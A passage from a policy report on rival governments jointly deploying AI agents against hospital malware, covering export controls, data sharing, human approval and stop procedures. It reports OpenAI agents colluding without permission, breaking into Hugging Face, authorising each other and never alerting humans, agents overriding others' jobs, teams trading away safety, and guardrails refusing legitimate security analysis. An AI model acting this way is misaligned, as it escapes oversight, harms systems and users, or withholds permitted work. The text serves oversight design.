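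Keeping the secret from the agent is safer. A separate program can hold the figure and release capacity one unit at a time, without giving the agent the remaining total. The messaging software can also reject anything that doesn't fit the fixed fields. The agents' behavior would still reveal some information. If A's agents slowed down in the seventh hour, B might guess that A's reserve was low.

### When withholding makes the team fail

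A government could take this caution too far. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents in which each agent held only part of the facts. In one set of tasks, the agents had to answer a medical question about a patient. In another, they responded to a disaster, with the facts divided among parties such as hospitals, emergency services and transport authorities. The researchers also gave one agent false evidence and added false statements to the agents' shared notes.

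They scored the final answer and, separately, the shared record that the agents had built. A good record kept the true facts and left out the false ones. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the medical questions that required the agents to combine what they knew.

| Information the agents had | Score of the shared record | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Divided among agents, all true | 58.3% | 79.7% |
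| Divided, with one agent misled | 56.0% | 71.4% |
| Divided, with false statements in the shared notes | 29.6% | 67.1% |
| Divided, with both kinds of falsehood | 28.7% | 62.7% |

Dividing true facts among the agents was enough to lower both scores, even though no agent had a reason to hide anything. GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, also did worse, dropping from 96.8% correct answers with complete information to 79.7% with divided facts and both kinds of falsehood.

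Wan and colleagues did not test agents that withhold facts on purpose, so their results are indirect evidence about rival states. But agents under orders to keep secrets are unlikely to pool their facts better than agents free to share them.

Across seven models and three groups of tasks, teams gave the right answer 64.7% of the time but identified the misled agent only 14.3% of the time. They often answered correctly despite a faulty record because the question didn't depend on the false parts. When Wan and colleagues asked for a broader treatment plan in 100 medical cases where the answer was right but the record was faulty, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with those based on a correct record. In the outbreak, a false report that network 73 is clean does no harm while everyone is working elsewhere, until the agents use the list in the eighth hour to decide which networks are safe to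 reconnect.

Wan and colleagues also built a remedy, ReGround, which compares the agents' private evidence, identifies the least reliable source and checks the shared record fact by fact before answering. It improved the record's score by 82.9% on average and the share of correct answers by 17.6%. But ReGround requires access to all the private evidence, which two rival governments would be reluctant to give. They could use a weaker version, in which each state checks the shared list against its own secret data and marks each entry "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown" without saying why. If B marked the entry for network 73 "contradicted", that would prompt a new scan without revealing to A how B knew.

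When the shared notes contained false statements, teams also did better if they discussed their private evidence before seeing the notes. A's agents should likewise scan a network and record their own conclusion before they read B's reports on it.

The governments can find out by experiment how little information they need to share. They could repeat the joint test, leaving a different field out of the status reports each time, such as the strain of malware or the time of the last scan, and count how many networks the team still clears. If removing a field makes no difference, they can leave it out.

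### What the law allows

Export controls limit what two governments can share, even if both are willing. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has covered remote access to advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rule to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the limits on chip sales. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring controls on remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

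A company now needs a licence to export or transfer such chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these companies have their headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which TechCrunch estimates is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

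The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also covers indirect access through an intermediary, and chips already in place if their use changes. Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

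Six agents might need a few dozen chips, which is far below the threshold. But the threshold applies to the total computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to the companies covered, so a small addition could push a busy centre over it. The rule is also written for companies, so lawyers would have to settle how it applies to a Chinese ministry.

The same rule removed an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had decided not to enforce. Other controls and sanctions may still make it illegal to send an advanced model to a rival.

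China's proposed controls concern the models more directly. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. The draft was open for comment for a month, but exporters had to start registering exports of all 40 technologies immediately.

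China's planned licence requirement for AI exports would apply to the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Running such a model on computers abroad would count as an export, but using it to answer questions over the internet would not, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt.

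Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that one of China's proposed bans would prohibit the export of core technology for AI agents that serve key information infrastructure, national defence or core government affairs. An agent that China built to protect its hospital networks might well fall under that ban, in which case China could not legally hand it over, even to help end an outbreak.

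Neither set of controls appears to stop a state from sending an alert or a status report. Both make it easier for each state to run its agents on its own computers and exchange messages than to run them on the other state's computers. If two governments want to do more than exchange messages, they should arrange the licences in advance, because a case-by-case review is unlikely to finish within a ten-hour operation.

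### Should rivals share safety tools?

Some tools might be worth giving to a rival even if the law makes that difficult. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch could have started a war, so locks on Soviet weapons also protected Americans. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

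The United States did not share the locks with Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), this was partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. That could have increased the overall danger even if the weapons themselves were safer. RAND also blames a lack of the earlier contact between experts that had helped in the Soviet case.

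The same objection applies to AI. Suppose A gives B the gateway that limits what an agent can do, and this cuts B's accident rate from one in 100 uses to one in 1,000. The total number of accidents would then rise only if B used its agents more than ten times as often. That could happen if B trusted the gateway enough to put agents in charge of power stations or weapons, where each accident would also be worse.

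Unlike a lock on a bomb, which doesn't make the bomb more powerful, AI safety methods can also make the AI better. RAND gives three examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil any values the model's owner likes, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can help train that skill. Research into how models work internally, which is mainly meant to make them safer, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs.

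RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if progress speeds up. It recommends that the two countries avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might even learn from these talks, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

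Bucknall and colleagues are more open than RAND to technical work, provided that it concerns verification, but both favour written procedures and are wary of sharing tests of dangerous abilities. RAND's advice dates from January 2025, when it judged that the United States clearly led China in technical safety. The Straits Times reports that Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap with American AI companies in the summer of 2026. A rival that has nearly caught up gains less from seeing its partner's methods, although a government that cares about relative gains may mind a small loss more when the race is close.

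In the outbreak, A can more safely share tools that would work just as well with a much weaker agent. These include a permission gateway, a log format and a stop button, which resemble the nuclear locks and reveal little about how to build a better model. A has good reason not to share a training method that makes an agent more reliable, because it doesn't meet that condition.

The two governments could also publish the gateway's code instead of giving it to each other. Each could then search it for backdoors, and China's draft controls would probably treat it as public technology. But whoever wrote the malware could read the code too.

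## Running the operation and stopping it

Suppose malware appears in hospitals on both sides of the border after the two governments have signed a mandate, tested their agents and agreed on what to share. The table divides the operation into six steps. Hour 1 begins when the agents start clearing networks.

| Step | What agents may do alone | What needs a human on each side | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
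| Opening the channel (before hour 1) | Scan their own state's networks, draft the alert | Sending and acknowledging the alert | No answer |
| Confirming the mandate (before hour 1) | Check signatures and hashes | Confirming the trigger and the list of 120 networks | A hash that doesn't match the tested agent |
| Dividing the work (before hour 1) | State their plans | Approving the order of work | A network that two agents claim, or none |
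| Acting (hours 1 to 10) | Scan, isolate, delete the named malware, restore from backups | Anything outside the permitted list | A missing report, or an agent that refuses to work |
| Comparing results (hours 7 to 16) | Repeat the scans, compare lists | Reconnecting hospitals across the border | Agreement without a new scan |
| Closing (end of hour 16) | Send final lists and stop | Cancelling log-ins, declaring the end | A log-in that still works |

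A channel may be of little use even after states agree to open it. China and the United States agreed in November 2023 to reopen a suspended hotline, but UA.News reports that contacts through it were limited. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen summit brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The AI channel may also start slowly, so each state should let its agents start on its own networks without waiting for the other state to answer.

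Dividing the work needs care because similar agents may all react to an alert in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and agents chose roads after a shared warning. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. A simple program should therefore assign 20 networks to each agent instead of letting the agents choose.

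An agent may refuse tasks once the operation starts. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, it first tried commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Agents that remove malware also have to handle malicious code, so the joint test should check for refusals, and each state should have a second tested model ready.

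The second scans begin in hour 7, because the mandate requires two clean scans six hours apart. A different agent from the same state should do the second scan, so that no agent checks its own work.

### Machine speed and human approval

At the normal pace, each state's three agents clear six networks an hour. If each network needs four actions (a scan, an isolation, a deletion and a restoration), an official in each state who takes five minutes to approve an action can approve enough for three networks an hour. The two states would then clear 60 networks in ten hours instead of 120. An official who took two minutes could keep up, but would have to make 240 decisions in that time and would probably stop reading the requests.

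The officials could instead approve classes of action beforehand. They might agree that an agent may isolate any machine that fails the agreed scan, and then see only the exceptions. If one network in ten produces an exception, each official has six decisions to make in ten hours and can give each proper attention.

Approval in advance depends on the officials foreseeing the important cases. A rule that lets agents isolate infected machines also lets them isolate an infected server that runs ventilators. The officials should list the machines that no agent may touch without asking. They should also require agents to check that a backup works before deleting files, and limit how many machines an agent may isolate in an hour. Without that limit, a badly worded rule could shut down dozens of hospitals before anyone noticed.

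It is unclear whether approving a class of actions, rather than each action, would satisfy the two governments' statements about human control. Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected talks on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. The commitment he described afterwards, in the interview that Rediff covered, concerns military decisions, and a hospital clean-up is not obviously one. The mandate should state that approving a class of actions counts as human approval, except for actions that affect the other state's networks, which both officials should approve each time.

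### When a clean-up looks like an attack

An agent that scans machines, cuts connections and deletes files does much of what an attacker does. Even if A's agents stay on A's networks, they might isolate a laboratory server that two hospitals in B rely on for test results. Staff in B would see only that the connection had failed during a cyber outbreak. B's agents might then escalate, as some models did in the crisis simulations.

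B's official would naturally call to ask whether A was responsible, but A might not know. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, and said it did not know which model powered them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. If asked on 16 July, OpenAI could have honestly but wrongly denied involvement.

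An official who is unsure should say "we know of no agent of ours doing this, and we are checking", and give a time for the next call. The alert form should also let a government report the cause as unknown. According to VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, but in the first hours a government may not know which has occurred.

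A can then send the gateway's log entries for those minutes, and B can check them against the hashes it has already received. Meanwhile, agents on both sides should stop any action that affects the other state and keep working on their own networks. An agent that suspects an attack may disconnect one of its own machines, but it must never strike back.

### When nobody checks the whole

Each agent may clean its 20 networks correctly without anyone checking whether the hospitals still work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same model.

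In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first target. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 costs an average of $1,445 per patient. This let the researchers see whether the agents gave up safety or savings.

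The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A government therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on a different task.

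Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it missed patients. Teams that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker in the news task.

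Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review each other's work, adding a group chat, making every programmer responsible for safety, and requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document before dividing the work and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The evidence is limited to Claude models working towards a shared goal.

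Two governments could easily write a joint safety document that says, for example, that no hospital may lose its ventilators or its blood bank records. They would find it harder to accept a single safety lead, because it would need authority over both states' networks. Each state could instead make one of its three agents the lead for its own 60 networks. The other two agents would then each have to clear three networks an hour and would use 30 of their 40 units, leaving less in reserve. Nobody has tested a team with two leads, and both could still fail to handle a problem that crosses the border.

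### When each side has its own agents

A group can also do worse when each party has its own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. In some runs, one agent served all the users, while in others each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

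| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

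In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, a shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Some agents did too little, while others interfered with work that wasn't theirs. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all on the computing budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did so. Runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. If two governments judged their agents only by the number of networks cleared, they could therefore favour an agent that overrides its partner.

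Agents also acted before they had read their messages. In at least 94% of the group order and booking runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed the purchase, but the agent had it in view at the time of purchase in only 47 to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs, blocking the purchase until the agent had read everything. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these repeats, compared with 46% in repeats without the block.

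Rival governments are unlikely to hand all 120 hospital networks to one shared agent, but they can use remedies that don't require one. The gateway could block an agent from reconnecting a network until the agent has read all its messages. The governments could also give every agent the same priority order. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a leader as with one. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%.

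These scenarios left room for compromise, and none of the users was trying to weaken another. The results therefore show that separate agents can do badly even without hostility, and rivals' agents might well do worse.

### When agents serve each other

Agents can also cooperate more than their principals want. Twice in 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents organised themselves without permission. In one case, starting in May, agents with web-research tasks made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki under more than 3,700 names and shared answers to their tasks there (Simon, 2026, *The Crowd in the Machine*). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

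The July incident was the intrusion into Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately on a cybersecurity test found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy. The agents that joined the attack obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. Agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

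Simon, who works at Microsoft and has studied how people communicate in disasters, asks separately whether such a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are true, and whether it stays within its authority. In July the agents coordinated fairly well. One directed hundreds of others, although agents sometimes overwrote each other's work. But they acted on the false belief that a grader would inspect how they had solved their tasks. Most already had the correct answer, and the attack did not improve their scores. They also went far beyond what anyone had authorised.

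Some agents adopted digital signatures to check who was writing to them. About 19 posted public keys, and several hundred messages carried signatures, though the agents did not check them consistently. The signatures did not correct the false belief, because the agents were repeating a claim that none of them had verified. In the outbreak, six agents could all sign a statement that network 73 is clean while relying on the same faulty scan, so a second confirmation is useful only if it comes from a separate scan.

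Agents also gave one another permission to act. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised its next step might be unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. In a joint operation, the gateway should accept an approval only if an official has signed it with a key that no agent can use.

Some agents refused to take part in the July attack, but Simon notes that only a handful considered alerting a person and none did. The joint test should include a partner that suggests a forbidden shortcut, such as accepting each other's reports without a scan. To pass, an agent should have to refuse and tell its official.

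All these agents came from one developer, so the incidents do not show that rival states' agents would do the same. Simon also cautions that the two incidents share a development context and are not independent. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder argue that the public evidence is not enough to tell whether the agents valued the group's success for its own sake or only as a means to shared goals. If it was only a means, cooperation should stop when the agents' goals diverge, which would make collusion between rivals' agents less likely. In the outbreak, though, both sides' agents share the goal of finishing the list.

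### Who can stop it

One official should be able to stop the operation, but restarting it should require two. Under the mandate, each official can stop only their own state's agents, and the other state's agents should then pause any work that depends on the stopped agents. The gateway should immediately block any agent that tries to enter the other state's networks or alter a log, without waiting for a person.

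Less clear alerts need a time limit for checking them. Since July, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity after a very serious alert if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false. In the outbreak, six agents would clear six more networks in that time, so a better limit would be 15 minutes, the interval between progress reports.

An agent told to stop should finish or undo the step it is on, because freezing partway might leave a hospital with half its files restored. It should also keep infected machines isolated and tell the hospital's staff what still doesn't work. The governments should test how agents stop as carefully as they test the clearing.

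Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed during the July incident were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is impossible. "Cannot clear" should therefore be a valid status for a network, and an agent that reports it honestly should score better than one that tries something forbidden.

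### When one side leaves

If B leaves after five hours, about 30 of its 60 networks are still infected. B's agents should stop their current work safely, send a final list and accept no more requests from A's agents. An agent that kept helping A after its own government ordered it to stop would be colluding, even if its work saved a hospital. B's government can still use the same agents, under new instructions, to clean its own hospitals afterwards.

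A's agents should treat unexplained silence from B as a fault until A's official has spoken to B's official. If B has left the operation, A's agents should block connections from B's infected networks and rescan any of A's networks that those connections could have reached. They can then use their reserve to finish A's list sooner. They must not enter B's networks to finish B's work, however urgent it seems, unless B's government asks them to.

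Access should end automatically. Each log-in could expire after an hour unless an official of the state that owns the network renews it. When the operation closes or one side leaves, the officials should cancel the agents' message keys and remove their addresses from the lists of permitted traffic. They should then check that the old log-ins no longer work. The telephone line between the officials should stay open until both sides have finished.

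OpenAI's experience shows why the two sides should find the cause of a failure before they restart. In early July its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt a system that the agents had misused, which also erased the agents' message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. An internal team had seen signs of the problem in late May, but the leaders handling the July response did not yet understand how serious it was.

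### The joint review

The mandate should set a date for a joint review, perhaps two weeks after the operation ends, and require both sides to keep their logs until then. The reviewers could take up Simon's three questions by looking for work that agents duplicated or missed, false reports and the agents that relied on them, and actions that nobody had approved. A team that cleared all 120 networks could still have made or relied on false reports, or acted without approval.

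Neither side will want to share everything. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, spent six days reconstructing the July incident, according to Axios. But OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of its agents' reasoning, Simon reports, and they had to paraphrase the rest. Rival governments would probably allow less. Paul Triolo, the specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long an incident channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Each state could therefore investigate its own agents in private and give the other a timeline, the log entries for every disputed action, and a list of what it has changed.

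The two governments would have to write their own rules for these reports. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Each side should report anything that could still endanger patients, such as a network wrongly marked as clean, to the other within minutes instead of waiting for the review. If the governments can't agree on whether an action was a fault or deliberate, the review should record both accounts beside the log entries and still settle which technical changes each side will make.
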